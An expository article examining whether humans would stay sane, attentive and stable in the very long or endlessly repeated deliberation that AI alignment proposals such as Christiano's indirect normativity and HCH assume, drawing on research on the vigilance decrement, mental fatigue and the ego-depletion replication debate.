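# Psychological stability of humans in very long or endlessly repeated deliberation

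## Proposals that rely on a person thinking for a very long time

Idealized deliberation is a hypothetical process in which a person thinks under favourable conditions for as long as they need, and others then treat the conclusion as authoritative. Philosophers have long used the idea to explain what makes a judgment correct. On ideal observer theories in ethics, for example, an action is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, use the idea because they cannot write down the goal they want to give a machine. They instead define the goal as whatever a particular person would say after thinking about it for long enough.

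These proposals may require a person to think for a century or much longer. No one has ever spent a century on one question. The proposals depend on the person's mind still working properly throughout, and whether it would is a psychological question.

### Why define an answer by thinking that nobody has done

A utility function that captured everything a person cares about would give each possible world a number for how good that world is. According to *Indirect decision theory*, an essay on Arbital, a website for explanations of mathematics and AI, such a function probably has no simple description, and the person does not know it anyway. The essay therefore defines the value of a world as how good the person would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection.

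These proposals can refer to the result of reflection that has not happened, because a definition can fix an answer that nobody has worked out. For example, a very remote decimal digit of pi is already either 7 or not, even if nobody has calculated it. A machine could also often guess the result without carrying out the reflection. It could guess, for example, that a decent person would be unlikely to conclude after a hundred years that torture is good.

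The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this family of approaches indirect normativity. Pablo's wiki entry *Indirect normativity* describes it as specifying an AI's values by reference to something like what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions, rather than stating them directly. This approach doesn't require us to understand ethics today, because the imagined thinker has time to work it out. However, the thinker's faults carry over into the AI's goal. If the person loses their mind in year 60, whatever they write in year 100 still defines the goal, and there is no other standard for judging it wrong.

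### One person with an unlimited computer

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later worked at OpenAI, formalized the idea in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). He believed he had given the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions, but he did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

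The construction combines a mathematical description of one human brain, specified by brain-imaging data, with a description of an ideal computer with unlimited speed and memory. The emulated person in effect sits at a terminal, where they can run any program and think for as long as they like. They then submit an output that determines what the machine values. Nobody has to run the emulation, because the machine acts on its best estimate of the output.

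Christiano's informal example gave the person a hundred years to think, and readers on the forum LessWrong soon discussed the psychological effects. One asked him to imagine being kidnapped, put in a box and told to spend the rest of his life on an obvious moral question, such as whether to cure a certain man of cancer. The prisoner might become resentful, fall mentally ill after the first ten years, or give the wrong answer out of spite. Entertainment might not help, since it could distract him or change his values.

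Christiano replied that this prisoner has infinite computing power and would probably start by building an extremely pleasant place to work, then a community of copies of themselves or emulations of other people to work with. He granted that the person's values might change along the way for other reasons. Another reader thought the task hopeless for one individual, who would have to organize a productive society of emulated minds while keeping their own values from changing throughout.

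It is unfair to describe a workshop with unlimited resources as a box. Even given Christiano's reply, though, a lot depends on the first stretch, when one person, alone and in very strange circumstances, makes the choices that shape everything afterwards.

### The same two days, over and over

Christiano's later proposal doesn't require anyone to live for a very long time. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, on Arbital, he gives a person a question and a few days to answer it. The person may reason, write programs, consult a friend or run an experiment. They also have an oracle, a function *J* that takes any question and immediately returns an answer.

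*R(J)* is the function that turns each question into the answer the person gives when *J* is their oracle. *R(J)* should be at least as good as *J*, because the person can always ask *J* and copy the reply. If *J = R(J)*, the person gives the same answer as the oracle to every question, so more reflection of this kind changes nothing. Christiano says that such a *J* reflects the person's considered judgment. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such *J* exists, provided that *J* may answer partly at random.

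Chess shows how short stretches of thought can add up. To decide whether white wins from some position, the person lists white's legal moves and asks the oracle about the position after each one. The oracle's answers come from the same person doing the same thing one move later, and so on until checkmate, which anyone can recognize. As long as the person makes sure the game cannot loop, the final answer is correct, even though no one along the way has thought about more than one position. The process is "the same two days unfolding over and over again", with the same person and surroundings but a different question each time.

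Christiano raised two doubts himself. The first was that a four-year-old with the same oracle would still have nothing sensible to say about political economy, and neither would an adult who had only a few seconds. The person therefore needs enough time to ask how to approach the question and to absorb the reply. The second was that an answer might be written so that anyone who reads it writes the same thing again. Such an answer would satisfy *J = R(J)* but be worthless. Christiano thought this extreme case unlikely, partly because people can answer some questions without consulting anything, and he hoped that very fine-grained checking would catch the milder cases. Bad answers of this sort would work even on a rested reader in the first hour of the first day.

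### HCH, weak and strong

*Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018), a post first published in 2016, gave the proposal its lasting name, HCH, which stands for "Humans consulting HCH". In it, Hugh has a question-answering machine that perfectly imitates what Hugh would say if he had the machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this the best way he then had to precisely specify a human's enlightened judgment, though he said it had plenty of problems.

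The usual picture is a tree in which each node is a copy of the person working on one question. Higher nodes pass sub-questions down, and lower nodes pass answers back up. Each copy must answer and stop within a time limit, measured in subjective time, meaning time as that copy experiences it. Rafael Harth, commenting on Christiano's post, described HCH as a family of schemes with two settings, the human and the amount of time each copy gets. He pointed out that the scheme has to freeze a copy while it waits for answers to its sub-questions, which makes every reply seem instant to the copy.

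Ought, a research organization that studied how to split hard thinking into small pieces, ran into the problem that real people cannot be paused. In Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, the basic unit is a human worker with 15 minutes. If the timer stops while the worker waits for sub-answers, the worker keeps thinking, so the timer no longer limits their thinking time. Ought preferred to hand the unfinished page to someone else, although this loses whatever the first worker had in mind but had not written down.

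Zhu (2018), in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, distinguishes two versions of HCH. In weak HCH, a copy receives a question, may ask sub-questions, and returns an answer. In strong HCH, the copies can also talk to each other directly and read and write a shared memory. To show why the difference matters, Zhu gives the example of a person who knows no calculus and has to build a rocket. Weak HCH would struggle, but strong HCH could build up the missing knowledge in the shared memory, with each human doing small jobs like an ant in a colony. According to Zhu, most people take "HCH" to mean the weak version, while Christiano had come to mean the strong one.

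The difference between weak and strong HCH matters greatly for the psychology of the copies. In weak HCH, every node is a fresh copy that starts from the same saved mental state, with no memory of earlier runs. Strong HCH allows follow-up messages. In Ought's description, each message to an existing copy produces a new version of that copy that remembers the earlier exchange. A copy that answers hundreds of follow-ups accumulates more and more experience, and the time limit restricts this only if it applies to all the messages together.

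Nobody can build an unbounded tree of perfect copies, so Christiano's practical programme approximates one by alternating amplification and distillation. Amplification makes a system of modest ability stronger but slower, typically by letting many copies of it split up a task. Distillation trains a new, faster system to do what the slower one does, with some loss of ability. In *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, Chi Nguyen (2020) explains that amplification raises a system from level *X* to *X + a*, distillation lowers it to *X + a − d*, and the cycle is worth repeating as long as *a* is greater than *d*. The Go program AlphaGo Zero improved in much the same way, by searching through possible moves and then training itself to pick good moves with less search. In such a programme, a trained imitation, meaning a machine-learning model trained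 to answer as the person would, can fill the role that a human has in HCH.

### How much thinking

Zhu tries to show that a person of fairly ordinary ability could solve almost anything with enough time, and estimates how long it would take to prove Fermat's last theorem starting with only arithmetic. Zhu supposes that someone with an IQ of 180 could do it in 2,000 years, and that each 20-point drop in IQ, down to 120, makes progress 100 times slower. A person with an IQ of 120 would therefore need 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, which is two billion.

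That is 25 million lifetimes of eighty years. The ratios are suppositions, and their exact values matter little. A bigger problem is that the calculation counts only the speed of insight. It assumes that after 1.9 billion years the person still wants to prove the theorem and can still use their notes. Zhu suggests, as a reason for hope, that some humans may have passed a threshold of rationality beyond which long thinking, free of adversarial pressure, leads them only to correct conclusions. No one has been observed for even a ten-millionth of the time in the Fermat example, so this is untested at that scale. Christiano has been more guarded. He once remarked in passing that one would not automatically get alignment from a human who somehow lived for 10,000 years either.

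A tree supplies the same quantity of thinking without the long life. Take a tree in which each node asks ten sub-questions, with seven levels counting the top one, so that the copies on the lowest level answer unaided. The number of nodes is

1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 + 1,000,000 = 1,111,111.

If each copy runs for two hours, the total is about 2.2 million hours, or roughly 254 years of continuous thought, though no copy runs for longer than two hours. Each further level of the tree multiplies the total by about ten. At fourteen levels it is roughly 2.5 billion years, more than Zhu's figure.

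The same total hours of thought can produce different amounts of work, because a single thinker in year 250 has 249 years of experience to draw on, whereas a two-hour copy has only what the original person knew and whatever is on the page in front of it. In the discussion under *Humans Consulting HCH*, the commenter cousin_it asked what a tree could solve with ten levels, ten queries per person and one day each, which amounts to about three million years of thought. Christiano guessed that it was in the ballpark of getting from no calculus to general relativity, at least if copies could pass each other references to stored material, and said that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day is not enough even to become fluent in calculus. This objection is about ability, but the obvious remedy, giving each copy more time, has a psychological downside.

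### One long life or a million short ones

In the 2012 proposal, one mind runs for a very long time, so small risks of change accumulate. Nguyen gives the example of Kim, who is very unlikely to steal just for fun but whose motives have some small chance of changing each year. This hardly matters over an ordinary life. Over 10,000 years, however, Kim becomes quite likely to steal at some point, and after stealing once is more likely to do it again. As a made-up example, if the yearly chance of such a change were one in a thousand, Kim would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through 10,000 years unchanged.

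HCH starts a million copies of a person from the same mental state. Each copy runs only briefly, so nothing builds up inside it, but every copy shares whatever was present at the start, such as a blind spot, a bad mood or the effects of a poor night's sleep before the scan. Rare failures are also likely to appear somewhere in so many runs. If one run in a million went badly wrong, a tree of 1,111,111 nodes would contain about one such run on average. Nguyen describes a defence in which several copies do the same work and the majority decides. Copies that begin in the same state and read the same words are about as correlated as minds can be, though, and Nguyen notes that the defence fails if their decisions are perfectly correlated.

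The relevant human evidence depends on how long a single copy lives, and that time varies by a factor of almost two hundred even among proposals that keep the runs short.

| Time per copy | Where the figure comes from | Total in the seven-level tree |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Ought, for real human workers | 32 years |
| 1 hour | Harth's comment on *Humans Consulting HCH* | 127 years |
| 2 hours | an illustration only | 254 years |
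| 1 day | cousin_it's question to Christiano | about 3,000 years |
| 2 days | Christiano's considered judgment, on Arbital | about 6,100 years |

The totals assume that every copy uses its whole allowance. They don't show that a copy's situation changes somewhere between two hours and one day. A copy with two hours can finish in one sitting, while one with two days has to eat and sleep, will wake up on the second morning still inside the exercise, and has time to brood about where it is.

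### What could go wrong with the thinker

Three separate things have to hold up for the conclusion to deserve its authority.

Sanity here means that the person can still tell what is real, think coherently and act on purpose. A person could lose it through psychosis, or through depression so deep that they no longer care to answer. Alignment writers use the word more loosely. Zhu, for example, worries that a weirdly compelling argument might make a group of agents of any kind "go insane" and behave unpredictably, but a lone human can break down without such an argument.

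Quality of judgment is how often a sane and well-meaning person gets things right. It can decline undramatically, as when attention lapses in the second hour, or when the person accepts the five-hundredth similar question without careful checking because the previous 499 were fine. Repetition can also harden an opinion without new evidence.

Stability of values concerns what the person is trying to achieve. Some change is welcome, since long reflection would be pointless if it could not change a person's mind. The failure is value drift, a change in what a person cares about that the earlier person would not endorse on learning how it happened. Kim's new taste for theft is an example. The line is hard to draw, but Kim's coming to care about animals after learning how much they suffer is probably not drift.

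Some of these failures are easier to detect than others. A copy that breaks down will often return a visibly broken answer, so the node above can discard it and ask again. A tired copy's answer is slightly worse but looks normal. Drift is the hardest to detect, because someone whose values have changed may reason calmly and well from the new ones, and in the single long life there may be nobody left who remembers the old values and could object.

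## Attention and mental fatigue within a single sitting

A copy with two hours to answer a question may get worse at the work well before the time is up. Psychologists study two such changes. The vigilance decrement is the fall in detecting rare signals as a monitoring task goes on. Mental fatigue is the tiredness, reluctance and change in performance that follow long cognitive work. Both could affect every node in an HCH tree and every working day of a person who thinks for a century.

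### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more of them the longer they watched, although they were well trained and had good reason to try. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich et al., 2025) recounts that the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out in 1943 to find out why. He published his main experiment in 1948.

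Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the test, in which participants watched a six-inch pointer move round a plain white surface like a clock's hand, one step each second. The pointer skipped a step 12 times in every 20 minutes, and participants had to report each skip. A two-hour watch therefore contained 72 skips among about 7,200 movements, or one in a hundred. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break in between.

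Detection fell after the first half-hour of the two-hour session. Shalev calls the fall drastic and says performance then stayed low. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies book, puts the fall at about 10 percent, followed by a slower decline over the rest of the session. Later experiments with many other tasks gave a similar curve. According to the chapter, the decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. A US technical report, *Predicting Human Performance III*, also found that the loss was essentially complete in about 35 minutes, and called it small.

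Mackworth's longest watch lasted as long as a two-hour node. If a copy's attention declined as his subjects' did, the copy would be at its best for only the first 30 minutes. A much shorter limit would not avoid the problem, since a worker would already have gone through half of the decline by the end of the 15 minutes that Ought allowed.

### Seeing less, or reporting less

A watcher who misses more signals may have become worse at seeing them or more reluctant to report them. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. Each movement of the pointer gives the watcher an impression of how far it jumped. These impressions vary, so an ordinary step sometimes looks large and a double step sometimes looks ordinary. The watcher reports a signal whenever the impression passes a threshold called the response criterion. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average impression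 from a signal and the average impression from a non-signal, measured in standard deviations.

Take an invented watcher with a *d′* of 3 and a threshold 2 standard deviations above the average non-signal. If the impressions follow bell curves, this watcher reports 84 of every 100 signals (hits) and also reports 23 of every 1,000 ordinary steps (false alarms). An hour later the watcher catches only 69 signals in 100. At least three different changes could explain this:

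| State of the watcher | Hits per 100 signals | False alarms per 1,000 non-signals |
|---|---|---|
| At the start (*d′* = 3, threshold 2) | 84 | 23 |
| Stricter criterion (threshold 2.5) | 69 | 6 |
| Lower sensitivity (*d′* = 2.5) | 69 | 23 |
| Attention elsewhere for 18% of the time | 69 | 19 |

The hits are the same in the last three rows, so only the false alarms distinguish the explanations. Even then, lapses of attention are hard to spot because the standard formula ignores them. It gives a *d′* of about 2.6 for the last row, as if sensitivity had fallen.

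In easy tasks, a change in the criterion alone can also look like a loss of sensitivity. Suppose that *d′* is 4.5 and the threshold is 3.5. The watcher catches 84 signals in 100 and raises a false alarm about once in 4,300 non-signals. If the threshold rises to 4, hits fall to 69 in 100, but false alarms were already so rare that their drop is hard to notice.

The difference would matter to someone checking an argument for mistakes. Lower sensitivity makes a checker worse at telling bad steps from good ones, whereas a checker with a stricter criterion still notices when something looks wrong but lets it pass unless they are sure. An instruction to flag every doubt might fix the second problem.

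Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether sensitivity really falls during a watch. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of the field, describes the largest attempt to settle the question, a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues of 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. For each condition, they divided the fall in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the watch by a measure of the scatter in the data. The average was 0.71, a substantial effect, and sensitivity fell in the vast majority of conditions. See and colleagues concluded that the loss was real and much more widespread than earlier reviewers had thought. Those reviewers had believed that sensitivity fell only when events came fast and the watcher had to compare each one with a remembered standard.

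Thomson and colleagues later objected that modern tasks produce too few false alarms to support this. They asked people to watch a stream of words for the names of four-legged creatures. For one group, they added lures, the names of creatures without four legs, to produce more false alarms. When they compared only the targets and lures, the criterion still became stricter over time, but sensitivity did not fall. Klein and Feltmate accept that rare false alarms can produce a spurious loss of sensitivity, but they think Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the literature and were not justified in rejecting sensitivity losses altogether.

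A better method varies the strength of the signal and plots how often people report it at each strength. A stricter criterion shifts this curve sideways, and lower sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because someone who isn't paying attention misses even obvious signals. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, compared the first and last blocks of a task in 99 young adults and found all three changes. Román-Caballero and colleagues, in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, then fitted such curves to data from 553 people on another task. They found changes in criterion and lapses, but the apparent loss of sensitivity in those data disappeared.

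McCarley, Yamani and three colleagues have since reported similar results. In *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (2026), they tested 356 people at a forced pace of 40 trials a minute, with visual noise on the screen, which should have encouraged a loss of sensitivity. They found decisive evidence against such a loss. People became more reluctant to report signals and lapsed more often. A conference study by Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, supports the same conclusion. See and colleagues' conclusion now looks doubtful as a general rule. Late in a watch, people mostly still seem able to tell a signal from a non-signal if they are attending to it.

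### Why people stop attending

Resource theory holds that sustained attention uses up a limited capacity faster than it recovers. This is separate from ego depletion, the disputed claim that one act of self-control leaves less capacity for the next. Grier and colleagues (2003) point out that people keeping watch rate their mental workload as high on a standard questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index. This counts against the older explanation that their performance declines because the work is dull and easy and leaves them under-aroused. It doesn't show that a capacity is running out, since work can be hard from start to finish without using anything up.

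A second explanation for the decline in detection is mind-wandering. In *Propensity to intentional and unintentional mind-wandering differs in arousal and executive vigilance tasks* (2021), researchers interrupted people during a simple reaction-time task to ask what they were thinking about. People's minds had wandered at about two-thirds of the interruptions, more often unintentionally than on purpose. The rate rose between the first and second of four blocks and then levelled off, rather like the decline in detection. But people's minds may wander because the task has already tired them.

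Kurzban and colleagues (2013), in *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance*, argue that the feeling of effort tracks the value of what a person gives up by continuing a task, rather than the draining of a resource. The mental processes used to watch a clock, for example, could be used for something else, and performance falls as the alternatives become more attractive. The theory explains why better pay can improve the performance of exhausted people, which would be odd if they had lost the capacity to perform.

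Expectation may also play a part. People who begin a watch tend to overestimate how many signals are coming. As they learn the true rate, they adopt a stricter criterion and report fewer signals, even if they aren't tired. Klein and Feltmate say that an analysis of 30 published studies strongly supports this. A copy that checks many sound answers in a row might likewise become less ready to report errors.

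These theories imply different designs for an HCH tree. If attention runs down with use, each copy needs a short limit or proper rest. If fatigue depends on opportunity cost, a copy that cares about its question and has nothing better to do could keep working well for much longer. In *Advances in vigilance research*, an introduction to a set of new papers, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) cite two studies in which greater motivation and interest reduced the decline in performance, as well as mind-wandering or media multitasking. They take this as evidence against simple depletion, though they don't think any single theory explains everything.

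### Six hours of hard mental work

Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022), in *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control of economic decisions*, tried to combine the two sides. They objected to a pure opportunity-cost theory because the brain could switch to a better activity without making a person feel tired. They also noted that fatigue in burnout and depression stops people from enjoying the alternatives. They proposed that hard thinking changes the chemistry of the brain regions that control it, which makes further hard thinking more demanding.

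Forty people worked for six and a quarter hours on two tasks, with letters appearing on a screen every 1.6 seconds. In one task, they said whether each letter matched an earlier one, which was three letters back for the 24 people in the hard group and one back for the 16 in the easy group. In the other, the letter's colour determined whether they judged it as vowel or consonant, or as upper or lower case, and the rule changed 12 times as often in the hard group. Because both groups spent the same time on similar tasks, boredom and the passing of hours could not easily explain a difference between them.

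On the letter tasks themselves, both groups stayed above 80 percent correct all day, and accuracy fell by only about one percentage point per session in each. Both groups also said they felt more tired as the day went on, by about the same amount.

The difference between the groups appeared in their choices about money. After every block, people chose between €50 with a drawback and a smaller sum with little or no drawback. The drawback could be a wait, another half-hour of mental work, a half-hour on an exercise bike or a risk of getting nothing. The researchers had adjusted the sums so that each person took the smaller one about half the time in the morning. During the day, the hard group began to choose the smaller sum more often, except when the drawback was risk, while the easy group did not. The hard group's pupils also widened less during the choices, which suggests that the group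 was putting less effort into deciding.

Wiehler and colleagues explain the contrast by noting that a correct answer on the letter tasks earned a definite reward, whereas the benefit of a careful choice was hard to estimate. This finding bears most directly on idealized deliberation, because someone working on a hard moral question gets no reward for each correct step. A tired deliberator might therefore keep reasoning competently but settle for whichever answer takes the least further work. No one has tested this with moral questions.

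Mental fatigue may also begin within a two-hour limit. Mullette-Gillman, Leong and Kurnianingsih (2015), in *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies*, gave people 60 to 90 minutes of taxing mental work and found that their economic preferences and ways of choosing became less stable. The control group watched relaxing videos, however, so boredom or irritation could account for some of the difference. Bach, Brandstetter and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparison of Experimental Methods to Induce Mental Fatigue*, found that even a 16-minute task made people feel fatigued and respond more slowly, without making them more bored or sleepy.

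The 2022 study's evidence on brain chemistry is much weaker. Wiehler and colleagues used magnetic resonance spectroscopy to measure glutamate, the brain's main excitatory messenger. At the end of the day, the hard group had more glutamate than the easy group in the lateral prefrontal cortex, which people use to control their thinking, but not in the visual cortex. The researchers suggested that glutamate builds up outside the cells, where it can be toxic, and that the brain limits hard thinking to keep it down. But the groups differed mainly because glutamate fell in the easy group, which the researchers had not expected. They also acknowledged that their results were correlational.

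Möller (2022), in *Considerations on gradual glutamate accumulation related to cognitive task performance*, showed that the 10 to 11 percent difference in glutamate is too large to come from a buildup outside the cells. The difference corresponds to about 1 millimolar. The space outside the cells takes up about a fifth of the cortex, so if all the extra glutamate were there, its concentration would be about 5 millimolar, roughly a hundred times the level that kills neurons within minutes. Even if every synapse released its glutamate at once, the total would rise by only about 0.15 percent. Möller also pointed out that nobody had scanned the participants before they started work. He thought a change in energy metabolism was a likelier source of the signal, and left open the possibility that hard thinking uses up some other substance.

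Later work hasn't resolved the doubts about the glutamate build-up theory. *Neurometabolic predictors of mental effort in the frontal cortex* (2025) links glutamate, lactate and aspartate to people's willingness to make a mental effort, but it compares different people and does not follow anyone through a tiring day. The finding that people's choices change holds even if the glutamate explanation is wrong.

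### From watching a pointer to solving a problem

Mackworth's watchers waited for an event that came once in a hundred steps, at a pace someone else had set, and had nothing to work out. A person working on a hard question sets their own pace and can pause. Even tiny pauses seem to help. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that watchers do worse when events come at irregular intervals, which deprives them of short rests between events. An HCH node's work is probably most like Mackworth's task when the node checks the answers from the nodes below it, most of which are fine, for an occasional serious mistake.

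Making a task more complex has had opposite effects in different experiments. The same chapter describes people who monitored between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. In another experiment, people watched three displays, and their performance declined from the first signal. Fisk and Schneider found that once people had trained on a task for several hundred trials and could do it automatically, their performance stayed steady. Performance declined only on tasks that still needed deliberate control, which include deliberating about an unfamiliar question.

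Results are also mixed for tasks closer to thinking. *Using machine learning to simultaneously quantify multiple cognitive components of episodic memory* (2025), a study of people memorizing 240 items, found that neural signs of attention declined steadily over the session. Participants also remembered somewhat less, though not significantly so, and with only 16 data points the analysis could have missed a moderate decline. *Do All Paths Lead to Mental Fatigue* (2026) likewise reports that long mental tasks do not always reduce performance, and warns that what researchers call fatigue may often be partly boredom or mind-wandering. Wiehler and colleagues mention that professional chess players typically start making uncharacteristic mistakes after four or five hours. Chess is a better comparison for deliberation than watching a moving pointer, and it suggests that two hours of absorbing work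 may be well within a skilled person's range.

### What restores attention

In Mackworth's experiment, a half-hour break after the first half-hour fully restored performance. Klein and Feltmate describe an early experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in performance.

Mackworth also had some people wait for a telephone message, which came an hour into the two-hour watch and urged them to try harder. Their performance rose sharply. Shalev treats the message as motivating. Klein and Feltmate count the call as an interruption and say that urging people to be attentive had no effect by itself, so the ringing may have helped more than the words. Feedback has clearer support. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026), measured sensitivity during an 18-minute task fell by a standardized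 0.40 in people who received regular feedback and by 1.09 in those who did not. Meditation training may also improve sustained attention.

An HCH node would get few of these benefits by default. It seldom learns whether its answers were right. Consulting another copy gives it no rest either, because the reply seems instant. A designer would have to schedule breaks within the node's subjective time. Ten minutes off in every hour would leave a node that runs for two hours with 100 minutes to think.

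## Whether making decisions uses up self-control

A person who answers many questions in one sitting makes many small efforts of self-control, such as giving up a favourite idea or rereading a dull page. If the theory of ego depletion is right, each effort makes the next one harder. In its original form, the theory would be a problem for HCH, because a few minutes of hard choices could weaken a copy's later judgments, and no practical time limit would be short enough to prevent this.

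The social psychologist Roy Baumeister suspected that self-control runs on a limited supply of energy. In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, he recalls that the idea came partly from reading that navy sonar operators could not stay attentive even when a missed submarine might kill them. He also noticed that people who tried to diet and quit smoking at the same time did badly at both.

Baumeister and three colleagues published the founding experiments in 1998, using a design with two tasks. In a typical example from *Self-reports from behind the scenes*, all participants watch an emotional film clip, and the experimenters tell a randomly chosen half to hide their feelings. Everyone then does a second task, such as naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. If all self-control draws on one supply, the people who hid their feelings should do worse on the second task.

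### How 198 experiments could mislead

In 2010, Martin Hagger and colleagues pooled the published experiments. *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task* reports that they covered 198 tests from 83 studies, and *How to Make Nothing Out of Something* reports 10,782 participants. The average effect size, *d*, was 0.62. This is the difference between the control and depleted groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary within a group. If scores follow bell curves, a *d* of 0.62 means that a random member of the control group would outscore a random member of the depleted group about 67 times in 100.

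The experiments were small, averaging 54 people each. With 54 people split into two equal groups, *d* must reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant. If ego depletion did not exist and journals published only significant results in the predicted direction, the average published experiment of this size would still show a *d* of about 0.65.

Luck and selective publication alone are an unlikely explanation, though. Only about one experiment in 40 would succeed by chance, so 198 successes would require nearly 8,000 experiments. Far fewer would be needed if there were a small real effect, or if researchers tried several analyses and reported the best one. Baumeister argues that luck would have produced just as many results in the opposite direction, and that almost none exist. But researchers who expect depletion have little reason to write up an experiment in which tired people did better.

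In *Publication bias and the limited strength model of self-control*, Carter and McCullough (2014) looked for signs of missing experiments in the 2010 data. If small experiments report larger effects than big ones, the small experiments with weak results have probably gone unpublished. Statisticians can then extend the trend to estimate what a very large experiment would have found. Carter and McCullough found very strong signs of publication bias, and their corrected effect was no different from zero. The correction can be too large if the small experiments used stronger tasks.

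In 2015, Carter and three colleagues carried out a new meta-analysis that had stricter rules about which tasks counted and included unpublished experiments. After correction, they found a reliable effect only on standardized test scores. *How to Make Nothing Out of Something* objects that Carter's team discarded most of the relevant published work and relied heavily on unpublished studies from a small group of researchers. It also points out that their broadest average was still 0.43, but that figure was calculated before the correction, so it doesn't rebut the charge of bias.

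In *Developing an open science ‘mindset’*, Hagger recalls that he and Nikos Chatzisarantis had trouble reproducing the effect in their own laboratory. They noticed that many other laboratories had reported success, and decided to do the 2010 meta-analysis. A meta-analysis of published work tends to miss failures like theirs.

### Thousands of people and almost no effect

Researchers can avoid selective publication by registering their methods and analysis in advance and publishing whatever they find. *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016) did this in 23 laboratories with 2,141 people. *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications* (Drummond and Philipp, 2017) says that participants did an easy or difficult task involving the letter "e", and then a test of how quickly and steadily they responded to conflicting information.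 The effect size was 0.04. The original experiment had reported 0.69, according to the magazine Discover.

The first task may have been too weak. *Commentary: A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Dang, 2016) compares it with the 1998 version. In the original, people first crossed out every "e" until this became a habit, then had to resist the habit under more complicated rules, on a page that was hard to read. The 2016 version kept the complicated rules but gave people no habit to break. Baumeister says the organizers rejected all the other procedures he suggested because they wanted something quick that could run on a computer.

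A later team led by Dang found a small but statistically significant effect. In *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2020), 12 laboratories tested 1,775 people and found a *d* of 0.10, which rose to 0.16 when they excluded people who might have answered at random.

In *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) tried to test the theory in a way its supporters would accept. Vohs and Baumeister had written a reply to the 2016 study. Experts on depletion proposed the tasks, and the participating laboratories chose those they thought most effective and practical. The 36 laboratories tested 3,531 people.

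Twenty of the laboratories used the letter task and restored the habit-forming step, in which people crossed out every "e" for seven minutes. The depletion group then spent eight minutes under the harder rules. Everyone then tried to trace geometric figures, some of them impossible, for as long as they were willing. The other 16 laboratories asked people to write about a recent trip for five minutes, and the depletion group could not use any word containing the letters "a" or "n". Everyone then made estimates, such as the number of seeds in a watermelon.

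The overall effect was 0.06, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.14. The depletion group gave up on the figures about 27 seconds sooner than the control group, out of roughly 17 minutes. The effect on the estimates was 0.01.

An effect size of *d* = 0.05 is midway between the 2016 and 2021 results. At that size, the two groups' scores overlap by 98 percent, and a random member of the control group would outscore a random member of the depleted group about 51 times in 100. If 90 percent of undepleted people reached a given score, 89 percent of depleted people would reach it.

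Vohs and colleagues had excluded 30 percent of their participants under rules fixed in advance. When they included everyone, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant. Baumeister complains that an editor made a team with mixed replication results, apparently this one, hide its successful analysis in a supplement. But the paper's abstract reports both results, and the analysis the team had registered was the one with exclusions.

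### What happens with a longer first task

Baumeister's main defence is that most failed replications never depleted their participants. The 2021 data allow a partial check. People rated the restricted writing task as far harder and more effortful than ordinary writing (*d* of about 3.1). If effort alone drained self-control, their estimates should have been worse. However, across both kinds of task, the depletion group felt only slightly more fatigued than the control group (3.3 against 2.9 on a seven-point scale). So the defence holds only if depletion requires tiredness, which brief effort does not reliably produce.

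People who reported more fatigue did show a larger effect. But they rated their fatigue after the second task, so doing badly on it may have influenced how tired they said the first task had made them.

The defence is also a problem for the older literature, because Vohs and colleagues chose tasks that were common in it. If those tasks are too weak to deplete anyone's self-control, the earlier positive results with them need another explanation.

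Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested the claim about length directly in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*. Their first task lasted 30 to 40 minutes and required people to keep overriding the urge to look towards something that appeared suddenly. The second required them to respond to some signals and hold back on others. Across 14 laboratory and online samples totalling 2,078 people, the effect was between 0.31 and 0.35, with no detectable variation between samples.

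| Research | Scale | People | *d* | Overlap of the groups | Control-group member does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 meta-analysis, uncorrected | 198 experiments | 10,782 | 0.62 | 76% | 67 in 100 |
| Hagger and colleagues | 23 laboratories | 2,141 | 0.04 | 98% | 51 in 100 |
| *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* | 12 laboratories | 1,775 | 0.10 | 96% | 53 in 100 |
| Vohs and colleagues, with exclusions | 36 laboratories | 3,531 before exclusions | 0.06 | 98% | 52 in 100 |
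| Dang and colleagues | 14 samples | 2,078 | 0.31 to 0.35 | 86% to 88% | 59 or 60 in 100 |

The last two columns assume bell curves of equal width.

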